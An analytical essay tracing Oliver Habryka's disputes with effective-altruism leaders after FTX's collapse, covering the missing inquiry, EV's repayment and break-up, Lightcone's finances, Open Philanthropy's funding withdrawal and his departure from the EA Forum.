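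This is a good reason not to keep a person in charge merely because he means well. But Habryka may have relied on motives himself. He originally accused MacAskill of giving things up *for* prestige, which is a claim about what MacAskill wanted. When Habryka learned that CEA had probably not chosen EA Funds to impress Y Combinator, he still thought the decision was bad but found it less concerning, although CEA had done the same thing either way. His position makes more sense if it separates a person's ultimate goals from the means he habitually chooses. Someone who habitually courts prestige will probably do it again, even if his altruism is real. But then Habryka has to show that the habit exists, and the corrections removed some of his evidence for it.

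### Kagan's resignation and the missing inquiry

In April 2024 Rebecca Kagan explained on the Forum that she had resigned from EV's board because she thought EA's leaders were not taking the FTX affair seriously enough. The discussion soon turned to why nobody had investigated the movement's own part in it. The Mintz investigation for EV had produced no public account of that part.

Zachary Robinson, who had become chief executive of CEA about six weeks earlier, replied that he had contacted Kagan and wanted to engage seriously with such concerns, but only once he could do so thoroughly. He was starting a planned six-week break after a year running EV's American charity. Habryka didn't object to the break, but he said Robinson's wish to wait "rings a bit hollow" because Robinson had recently published an article in the *Washington Post* suggesting that EA had successfully investigated and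 reflected on FTX. Another commenter pointed out that Bankman-Fried's sentencing had determined when the article was published. Habryka understood the urgency but still thought publishing was the wrong decision.

Rob Bensinger, a member of the rationalist community, argued at length for an inquiry. Some people in EA had apparently tried to warn others about Bankman-Fried while 80,000 Hours and MacAskill were celebrating him, and Bensinger wanted to know what had happened to those warnings. He was open to leaving some names out of the public version.

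A sceptic replied that rumours are a poor way to detect fraud, so it hardly mattered how well they had circulated. A bank that relied on its executives hearing gossip would need a better system, whatever an inquiry found. Habryka said the weakness of rumours was one of his main reasons for wanting an inquiry. He believed EA's leaders still relied on them as their primary defence, and would continue to until someone showed in detail how that had failed. The sceptic thought the real obstacles were that few people in EA understand fraud management, and that the usual methods depend on a risk manager with formal authority, which nobody has over a loose movement. Habryka would have been happy with either an inquiry or a better system, but saw little effort going into either.

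Jason, the lawyer who had earlier estimated the legal costs of speaking, suggested that charities could ask for basic outside checks before accepting very large gifts. FTX's auditors had given no opinion on its internal financial controls, and he thought a competent accountant with access to its records would have needed only days to notice the mixing of customers' money.

Somebody objected that sophisticated investors had missed the fraud. Habryka replied that investors had less reason to look for it. Suppose they expect a stake to double, but see a 25% chance that the company is a fraud and they will lose everything:

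0.75 × 2 = 1.5 times the stake

The possibility of fraud halves venture capitalists' expected profit, which is a bigger effect than Habryka allowed, but the investment is still attractive. A charity that accepts stolen money may have to repay it after spending it, and its reputation suffers. Its leaders therefore have reason to worry about a donor whom a venture capitalist would back.

The fear of lawsuits came up again, this time with an example. The bankruptcy estate had sued Beckstead, and the case had only recently ended in a dismissal. One commenter proposed that donors guarantee the legal fees of people willing to speak. Plaintiffs with weak cases often win settlements because defendants cannot afford to fight. If someone else pays the defendant's lawyers, suing makes sense only when:

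chance of winning × amount the plaintiff can collect > plaintiff's legal costs

That would rarely be true for people with modest savings. The commenter added that the guarantee should not cover damages, since that would give plaintiffs more money to go after. This proposal answers much of the legal case for silence, and is less of a burden than Habryka's earlier suggestion that leaders simply accept the risk.

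A CEA employee gave Bensinger another reason for the delay. The Charity Commission was still investigating EV's British charity, and CEA feared it might misread a frank statement written for effective altruists, who hold themselves to unusually high standards. In the worst case, the Commission might take control of the charity. Bensinger no longer found the silence mysterious, but suspected that CEA was underestimating the harm of staying silent. The inquiry closed within weeks, on 22 May 2024, so this reason for the delay no longer applied.

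### The leaders' own list of reforms

As evidence that leaders had learned from FTX, one participant in the thread posted survey results from the Coordination Forum, an invitation-only retreat for people who lead or build the EA community. The results showed how much FTX had changed respondents' thinking and listed the changes they wanted, grouped by how many people had mentioned each.

Habryka replied that a change of mind is no evidence of a change for the better. As a deliberately extreme example, he said that if many EA leaders were secretly committing fraud, they too would have learned a great deal from FTX, mainly about how Bankman-Fried got caught. He said he had no evidence that this was happening. He argued that a high score was to be expected after a crisis this size, whether leaders had become more honest or more guarded. He wanted to see changes that would prevent future harm.

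The numbers behind the specific proposals also struck him as low. More than 50 people had attended, but only three respondents had raised integrity and naive consequentialism, or at most 6% of those present. That figure may mean little if respondents were writing down whatever came to mind, since people can support an idea without thinking to mention it. Habryka then went through the proposals:

| Proposal | Habryka's verdict, April 2024 |
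|---|---|
| Diversify funding and depend less on a few people | Little new funding, which he admitted is hard to find; more dependence on fewer leaders |
| Build whistleblower systems | None at any major EA organisation, as far as he knew |
| Prepare crisis teams, plans and communications | No teams or planning that he knew of, and no credible public investigation |
| Vet funders and leaders, and remove those responsible | No removals; more tolerance for public stories that differ from private reality |
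| Share warnings earlier | No serious effort, and rumours probably travelled less well than before |
| Trust people less by default | Probably happening, and good |
| Watch for stress and unilateral action | Nothing he knew of; the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove its chief executive was a bad sign |
| Value integrity and reject naive consequentialism | Both had got worse |

Habryka was wrong about whistleblower policies at EA organisations. A commenter who had researched the subject for a project on EA reforms replied that many organisations had them. GiveWell published its own, and EV's policies covered CEA, 80,000 Hours and its other projects. Habryka said he hadn't known this and that it seemed good. He still thought the legal protections for whistleblowers were too weak to matter, because he had checked how they applied to FTX and found that they covered only people who knew of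 a clear fraud. He cared more about discouraging libel suits against people who speak up.

Another commenter thought such policies probably protect people less in EA than elsewhere. Many members live on small grants and work at small organisations, and a few funders could retaliate against any of them. The policies would also have done little to protect the Alameda executives who raised the alarm in 2018, because those executives did not work for EV.

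Habryka qualified several verdicts with "to my knowledge", and the whistleblowing episode is a reason to take that qualification seriously. He was no longer close to EV or CEA, so either could have written a crisis plan without his knowing. His verdicts on integrity have a different weakness, since he offered almost no examples in the thread. When someone suspected him of withholding secrets about naive consequentialism, he said his reasons weren't especially confidential but would take a lot of explaining.

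### Who left and who replaced them

One commenter noticed that MacAskill had told the podcaster Sam Harris nearly the opposite of what Habryka was saying. When asked what had changed since FTX, MacAskill gave leadership turnover as his main example. Habryka agreed that many leaders had left but argued that they were the wrong ones, saying that those he trusted most on questions of honesty had burned out or given up.

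Habryka went through the departures, stressing that these were personal judgements. Max Dalton, whom he considered CEA's best chief executive to date, seemed to have burned out over FTX. Dalton's replacement, Robinson, came from Open Philanthropy, which was at odds with leaders' talk of diversity. Kagan had left EV's board in protest, and Nicole Ross, in his view the remaining member with the strongest moral compass on these questions, was leaving too. At Open Philanthropy, Claire Zabel had stopped running the team that funds community building, and Alexander Berger had replaced Holden Karnofsky as chief executive. Habryka believed Karnofsky had thought much more deeply about honesty than Berger had, and Berger's views on Wytham Abbey did not reassure him. He considered Shakeel Hashim's departure from CEA mildly good.

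He also acknowledged that MacAskill and Beckstead had left EV's board, which he called reasonable and real. This undercuts his earlier statement in the thread that nobody had been removed. However, he thought legal constraints and conflicts of interest had left them little choice. Another commenter agreed and added that seats on EV's board mattered less now that EV was being dismantled.

MacAskill and Habryka were partly judging reform by different tests. If reform means that people who heard warnings about Bankman-Fried should give up power, the turnover looks fairly good, because MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky, who had all heard them according to TIME, had left important posts. Habryka instead asked whether the people now in charge would behave better next time, so he could regret Karnofsky's departure despite the warnings. His test is arguably more important, but it depends on private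 impressions of character that outsiders cannot check, and his impression of MacAskill had already needed correcting.

Less than a year later, in his farewell to the Forum, Habryka complained that almost everyone who had led the community had stepped back and "abdicated that role". He had not wanted all of them to stay, since he had called for MacAskill's removal. But turnover on this scale was also a predictable result of the pressure he and others had put on EA's leaders, and the conscientious ones may have felt it most.

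### Repayment, the official inquiry and EV's break-up

EV's dealings with FTX are easier to check than its leaders' characters. EV repaid $26.8 million to the FTX estate. The British charity paid $4,246,503 of this, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), and the American one paid about $22.5 million. In exchange, the estate gave up its claims to roughly $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019, some of which the estate might have struggled to recover anyway. Robinson said that EV had already secured the money for the repayment and that none of its projects would have to contribute. EV therefore treated FTX's creditors better than Lightcone did, which returned about half of what it had received.

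The Commission had opened its inquiry in December 2022, after the British charity reported the loss of a major funder. Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024) reported that the Commission was concerned about perceived conflicts of interest, because two trustees had links to FTX's philanthropic arm, but found no evidence of improper conduct by the trustees. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the conclusion that it had "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity".

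None of this contradicts Habryka. The Charity Commission said it had wanted to ensure that EV had protected itself against financial or reputational damage, which is a separate question from why leaders had promoted Bankman-Fried. The inquiry does weaken his claim that EA had produced no credible public account of anything connected with FTX, though the account came from a regulator a month after he made the claim.

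EV's break-up is the clearest structural reform. In December 2023 Robinson announced that its projects would become independent organisations over the next year or two. While they shared a legal parent, one project's liabilities could threaten all the others, as the FTX claims had shown. Separation limits this risk and gives each project its own board, which comes close to the decentralisation that people at the Coordination Forum had asked for. Habryka gave EV no credit for the break-up in his list of verdicts. However, it doesn't address his worry about depending on a single funder, since separate charities can still apply to the same foundation.

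Robinson published his promised account, *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, in October 2024, about six months after replying to Kagan. He covered only what EV had done and the reforms the Commission had mentioned. He said it was not a full answer to what people had learned from FTX, referred readers to an appendix of reflections by prominent individuals, and warned that he would probably not comment much. He explained how EV had changed as a charity but did not address Bensinger's question from April about what had become of the warnings.

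## Rationalists, growth and Habryka's break with effective altruism

Habryka had doubts about EA well before FTX collapsed. In early 2022, when the movement was growing fast and FTX had just announced new funding, Lightcone ran a private conference for people working on EA community building and on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Habryka couldn't attend because of visa problems, but he wrote a memo for the attendees and published it that May as *On funding, trust relationships, and scaling our community* (2022).

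Habryka compared EA with a start-up. A young company has a few people, a half-formed idea, and time for the long conversations that build trust. Once customers want the product, the company hires quickly and uses up that trust. Among a thousand employees, it is hard to tell who believes in the project and who wants a share of the proceeds. Early leaders gradually leave, and the company becomes rigid and handles crises badly.

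Habryka thought EA had reached this later stage, at least in how it took in new people. Nobody could be confident that a stranger at the next EA Global shared the movement's aims. He feared a "market for lemons", an economist's term for a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad, so they pay less for everything and good sellers leave. He thought that within five years many EA leaders might each be the target of someone working full-time on how to get money, power or status out of them. Academics in competitive fields had told him that a quarter to three-quarters of their labs' lunchtime talk was about impressing committees and finding positions.

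He called these vague models and expected many details to be wrong. He also welcomed some of the growth, because preventing human extinction might require help from people who were mainly self-interested.

The mechanism is plausible, but FTX is an awkward example. Bankman-Fried came from the movement and later brought the money himself, so he was not a newcomer drawn in by EA's money. The memo urged readers to cherish the trust between people who had joined early, and that kind of trust may have helped Bankman-Fried survive the warnings about him. Habryka's model better explains the people who came looking for FTX's grants.

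Habryka favoured selective admission to EA Global as one remedy, calling the conference one of the few places where anyone could steer the movement's growth. He said he would probably stop attending if it let everyone in. Selective admission could exclude the "internet weirdos" he liked, since a committee may turn away odd people more readily than smooth opportunists. At Lightcone's own offices, he had given in to social pressure to exclude interesting but slightly awkward people, which he thought was probably "a terrible mistake".

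### The Berkeley offices

Lightcone had opened those offices in August 2021 for people working on AI risk, EA and rationalist projects. Three organisations made them their main base, and Habryka estimated that 500 to 600 people, including guests, used them in all. They cost about $3 million over a year and a half. Lightcone had meant to move them to a hotel it was renovating nearby, but in January 2023 it told members it would close them in March.

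Some of the reasons came from a list Habryka had written in October 2022, a month before FTX failed. He thought EA's aggressive recruitment had displaced much of the rationalist community in the Bay Area. He regretted this partly for personal reasons and partly because he believed rationalists "had more of the right components to think sanely about AI Alignment". Several alignment researchers had told him they thought more clearly after getting away from Berkeley, though he didn't know whether their work had improved.

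He also described influential people asking him to delete LessWrong posts or threaten the people who wrote them with moderation. The posts argued, for example, that OpenAI did not seem to take alignment seriously, or that gene drives against malaria were a good idea. None of those who complained had first left a comment arguing against the post. This is his most concrete evidence that concern for reputation was narrowing discussion, but he did not say that the complaints came from EA's new recruits. He also did not say how many rationalists EA had displaced, or how it had displaced them.

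FTX's collapse strengthened these doubts. Habryka wrote that FTX "doesn't feel like a particularly huge outlier in terms of the underlying generators", by which he meant the community's attitude to honesty and its habit of justifying aggressive plans with naive consequentialism. He said he was not confident about the details. The claim is hard to test because it concerns FTX's causes more than its scale. One of the examples he linked to was CEA's statement on Bostrom, which was evasive but far less serious than taking customers' deposits.

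Habryka also had doubts about his own work. He had made LessWrong look more respectable, and feared that this had narrowed what people felt able to discuss there. He thought people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that talking about the danger had often made others want to build powerful AI sooner. If so, anyone who helped the community grow might have been speeding up the AI development it feared. He thought the chance that Lightcone had done net harm was too high to justify the effort and money it was spending, though he didn't claim to know that it had.

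Much as the memo had predicted, one person at the office had told Ben Pace, Habryka's colleague, that it was often impossible to tell whether a newcomer was curious about research or was working out how to win rewards, because both kinds of newcomer asked such similar questions. Pace also admitted that for the previous year he had let people in largely according to their standing in EA, including whether they had major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. Lightcone had therefore helped to reward the status-seeking it disliked. But Pace's interviews with people at the office left him more hopeful, because he learned of benefits he hadn't known about.

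Habryka suspected that he was gloomy partly because his social world was becoming more professional and losing things he had liked about it. He noted that people in that position often invent "fancy rationalizations" for preferring the past. He also felt threatened by the growing expectation that people in alignment have advanced machine-learning skills. This is a good reason to discount his impressions of how the culture had changed, since he was judging it by how well it suited people like him. It matters less for the moderation requests, which happened regardless of how he felt.

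### EA's achievements and the rationalists'

The best reply came from a commenter who was a philosopher at Oxford when Giving What We Can was starting, and who admitted to some tribal loyalty. They pointed out that CEA and MacAskill had been heavily involved in global development and farm animal welfare, the parts of EA that had clearly worked. Donations to the Against Malaria Foundation had saved many lives. Rationalists, as a group distinct from EA, had much less to show.

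The commenter then used Habryka's argument against him, saying that if talk of AI risk had mostly sped up AI, the rationalists who developed those ideas deserved much of the blame. MacAskill's public career would then have been harmful to the extent that he spread their ideas, and good where he promoted malaria nets. The commenter added that people had repeatedly accused rationalist groups of becoming cults. One was Leverage Research, whose former members had described founder worship and sleep deprivation.

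Others answered that EA had produced Alameda, FTX and the troubled early CEA, and the commenter withdrew the claim that rationalist organisations were worse. Another reader questioned whether even GiveWell's charities do good overall, once one counts their effects on animals and the distant future. If those other effects are *k* times the near-term benefit to people, then:

total effect = near-term benefit to people × (1 + *k*)

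Most people implicitly set *k* at zero. If *k* is −1, the charity's benefit disappears, and if *k* is lower, the charity does harm. But this is little help to the rationalists, because most of LessWrong's intended benefits are in the future, where the uncertainty is greatest.

Habryka has said elsewhere that achievements in global health matter much less to him because he cares mostly about the long-term future and technology. This is probably the main disagreement. Someone who counts lives saved so far will find it hard to see EA as a large net harm, whereas Habryka judges it mostly by its effect on the development of AI.

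For rationalist achievements, he later pointed to a survey that Open Philanthropy ran in 2020. It asked people doing work it valued, in areas such as AI safety, what had helped them get there, and gave more weight to those whose work it expected to matter most. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* includes the resulting costs per point of impact:

| Programme | Cost per point (lower is better) |
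|---|---|
| SPARC, a mostly volunteer-run programme | $9 |
| LessWrong | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours | $88 |
| CEA and the EA Forum | $223 |
| CFAR, Lightcone's rationalist parent charity | $273 |

On these figures LessWrong was nearly five times as cost-effective as CEA, though CFAR was the least cost-effective of all. Eli Rose, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, thought the approach broadly made sense but doubted that it captured negative effects well. That is a serious gap because Habryka fears that some of the people LessWrong influenced are making things worse. In the same appeal he wrote that his wider community's harms were probably about as large as its benefits, and that he couldn't tell which were larger. He also thought no organisation had reduced the risk from AI more cost-effectively than Lightcone over the previous five years.

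### Who has a claim on donors' money

Lightcone still needed donors after closing the offices, and Habryka has unusual views about what donors owe. When someone argued that the EA community does not own its donors' money, he replied that people who had done valuable work meaningfully owned part of it. Many people, he said, had joined EA on an implicit bargain that some would do the work while others earned or raised the money to pay for it. Donors can back out at any time and spend the money on something else, but workers can't recover the careers they gave up, so they have to trust the donors.

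Habryka thought money and power should go to people according to the good they had already done, including by earning or fundraising, and he didn't want the community to vote on how to spend the money. He thought that in a fairer world some people would have received hundreds of millions of dollars. Lightcone applied a modest version of this idea to its salaries, offering people 30% less than they could have earned in industry. A programmer who could earn $300,000 elsewhere would get $210,000 and in effect donate the other $90,000. Habryka thought even this split favoured donors, because a salary leaves out the small chance of becoming very rich.

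The argument is strongest for people who made careers in finance because friends in EA had agreed to do the direct work. It is much weaker for Moskovitz, whose fortune came from Facebook and who had made no such agreement with the people he later funded. Habryka acknowledged that Open Philanthropy was a messier case and that many donors don't feel they are part of any trade. His rule would also need an agreed way to measure past impact, and he was unsure whether his own work had done good or harm.

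It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a funder as dominant as Moskovitz's foundation should say openly what it won't support. A commenter argued for this in *lukeprog's quick takes*, a thread about conservative policy work that the foundation apparently would not fund. The commenter did not object to donors following their values, but wanted people to be able to plan. Someone who learns that nobody will pay for a cause might decide to earn money for it instead of working on it.

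### Open Philanthropy's withdrawal

In 2024 Berger announced that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would stop funding several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants. He apologised to the grantees for the surprise and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. He did not publish a full list of the areas, but commenters said they included wild animal and invertebrate welfare and research on whether digital minds matter morally. According to Lightcone's appeal, Open Philanthropy could also no longer use Good Ventures' money for organisations that did almost any "rationality community building", even as a small part of their work.

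In an exchange on the Forum, Habryka called this a blacklist of methods and conclusions. He argued that AI risk is too complicated for a funder to decide in advance what people may conclude about it. Research on digital minds, for example, might change how people should try to control AI. He thought funders should judge people by their consistency, the accuracy of their predictions and their track record. He also thought donors such as Tallinn had come to EA partly because it took strange ideas seriously.

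Moskovitz answered that defending grants takes attention and energy as well as money, and that he had less to spare for projects he didn't strongly believe in. He wrote that he had "deferred for a really long time, until it became too much". He objected especially to rationalists' "decoupling", the practice of judging an idea separately from its associations and from the person proposing it, because he thought it made room for people he found objectionable. He no longer wanted to see someone he loathed given an audience and then learn that he had "paid for the platform". He wrote of EA's norms, "I can control whether I fuel it". He told Habryka that rationalists should find funders who shared their approach, and suggested that the episode might be evidence about how their ideas came across.

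Habryka granted that some update of that kind was appropriate. He also told Moskovitz that he thought the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were bad for the world, though he expected most readers to disagree.

In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast episode from May 2025, Habryka claimed that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024. As a result, he said, a project had to be *obviously* safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy sent a written response but no guest. A listener, who admitted knowing little of the background, replied that Moskovitz's objection was mainly moral, and that Habryka tends to turn moral disagreements into accusations of caring about appearances.

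The listener's reading fits Moskovitz's words better. He complained that everyone else had framed the debate as being about reputation, when he cared about what he was responsible for. Reputation played some part, since he had earlier said that unusual projects such as work on digital minds could hurt the wider movement. But a donor can refuse to fund a platform he finds repugnant without trying to protect his image.

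Habryka's point about dependence doesn't rely on anyone having a bad motive, because when one person supplies most of the money, even his sincere dislikes can make people careful about what they say. Moskovitz conceded that there was "empirically a chilling effect" from his decisions, but said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. His concession isn't independent confirmation, because he was relying on Habryka's account of how people at Open Philanthropy felt.

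Habryka said Open Philanthropy had made the dependence worse by refusing to fund his work on Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to help new donors give money away. Another commenter was puzzled because the programme already had a wealthy backer in Tallinn. Habryka explained that he had wanted help building and running it so that it could attract other donors. Moskovitz accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

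Lightcone lost two of its three main funders, FTX and Open Philanthropy. Tallinn was also holding back half of what he would otherwise give through the third, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to recover part of his help with the FTX settlement. Habryka's rough estimate of what remained was:

1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of the earlier funding

Individuals made up much of the difference. The crypto entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each in 2023, and in 2025 Lightcone raised roughly the $3.1 million it needed. It survived, but as a much smaller organisation that had to appeal to the public every year. Habryka blamed the loss of Open Philanthropy's money on politics, and said most of the funder's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. Rose agreed that LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety, but said Open Philanthropy had never decided whether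 to renew Lightcone's grants, and he wasn't sure what it would have chosen.

In October 2025 Good Ventures became open again to funding work on digital minds and said it would consider some conservative AI policy projects. Habryka reported soon afterwards that Lightcone still seemed to be excluded from funding.

### Leaving the Forum

Habryka deactivated his Forum account in March 2025. He wrote that his comments there now had little point and did at least some harm. In his view, the independent intellectual community he had joined had given way to one shaped by a closed group of leaders with "little history of intellectual contributions". He no longer saw how arguments on the Forum could affect what EA did about AI or its own governance. He also wrote that people who tried to hold others to account faced censure and loneliness.

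Habryka urged Sarah Cheng, who was taking over the Forum, to separate it from CEA. He estimated that a great team would need only 3% of CEA's budget to run it. He thought the Forum could raise its own money, because most people would credit it with more than 3% of CEA's impact. However, a separate Forum might still have had to ask Open Philanthropy for funds.

A CEA employee who helps run the Forum replied that it did change decisions. The employee knew of at least two cases where someone with power outside EA had acted on something they read there, and believed that many EA leaders still read it even if they rarely posted. The employee added that leaders often feel unable to ignore criticism. Another commenter, who shared many of Habryka's views, found this worrying because it suggested that leaders respond to popular criticism whether or not it is good. The employee agreed that this was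 not ideal.

The reply gave no details of the two cases, but Hashim's apology over the Bostrom statement also suggests that criticism could have an effect. Habryka's despair makes more sense for larger demands, such as a public inquiry into EA's part in the FTX affair, which two and a half years of argument on the Forum had not produced.

The break was less complete than his farewell suggests. He kept working with CEA's Forum team behind the scenes, and a few months later Lightcone received money from the EA Infrastructure Fund, part of EA Funds, where he had once chosen grants. He has continued to praise some of EA's early institutions. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he said GiveWell had earned donors' trust, including Moskovitz's, by letting them follow its reasoning. He criticised the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which still supported Lightcone, as too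 averse to risk.

Habryka's worry about growth has come up again since he left. Abraham Rowe (2026), in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, recalled nearly leaving EA at the height of FTX's spending, because so much money seemed to be lowering the community's standards. He had drafted a post about one of his concerns at the time, and regretted not speaking up. In May 2026 he had similar feelings about Anthropic, whose employees may become some of EA's next large donors. This time he published his concerns, though he wasn't sure how far to trust them.
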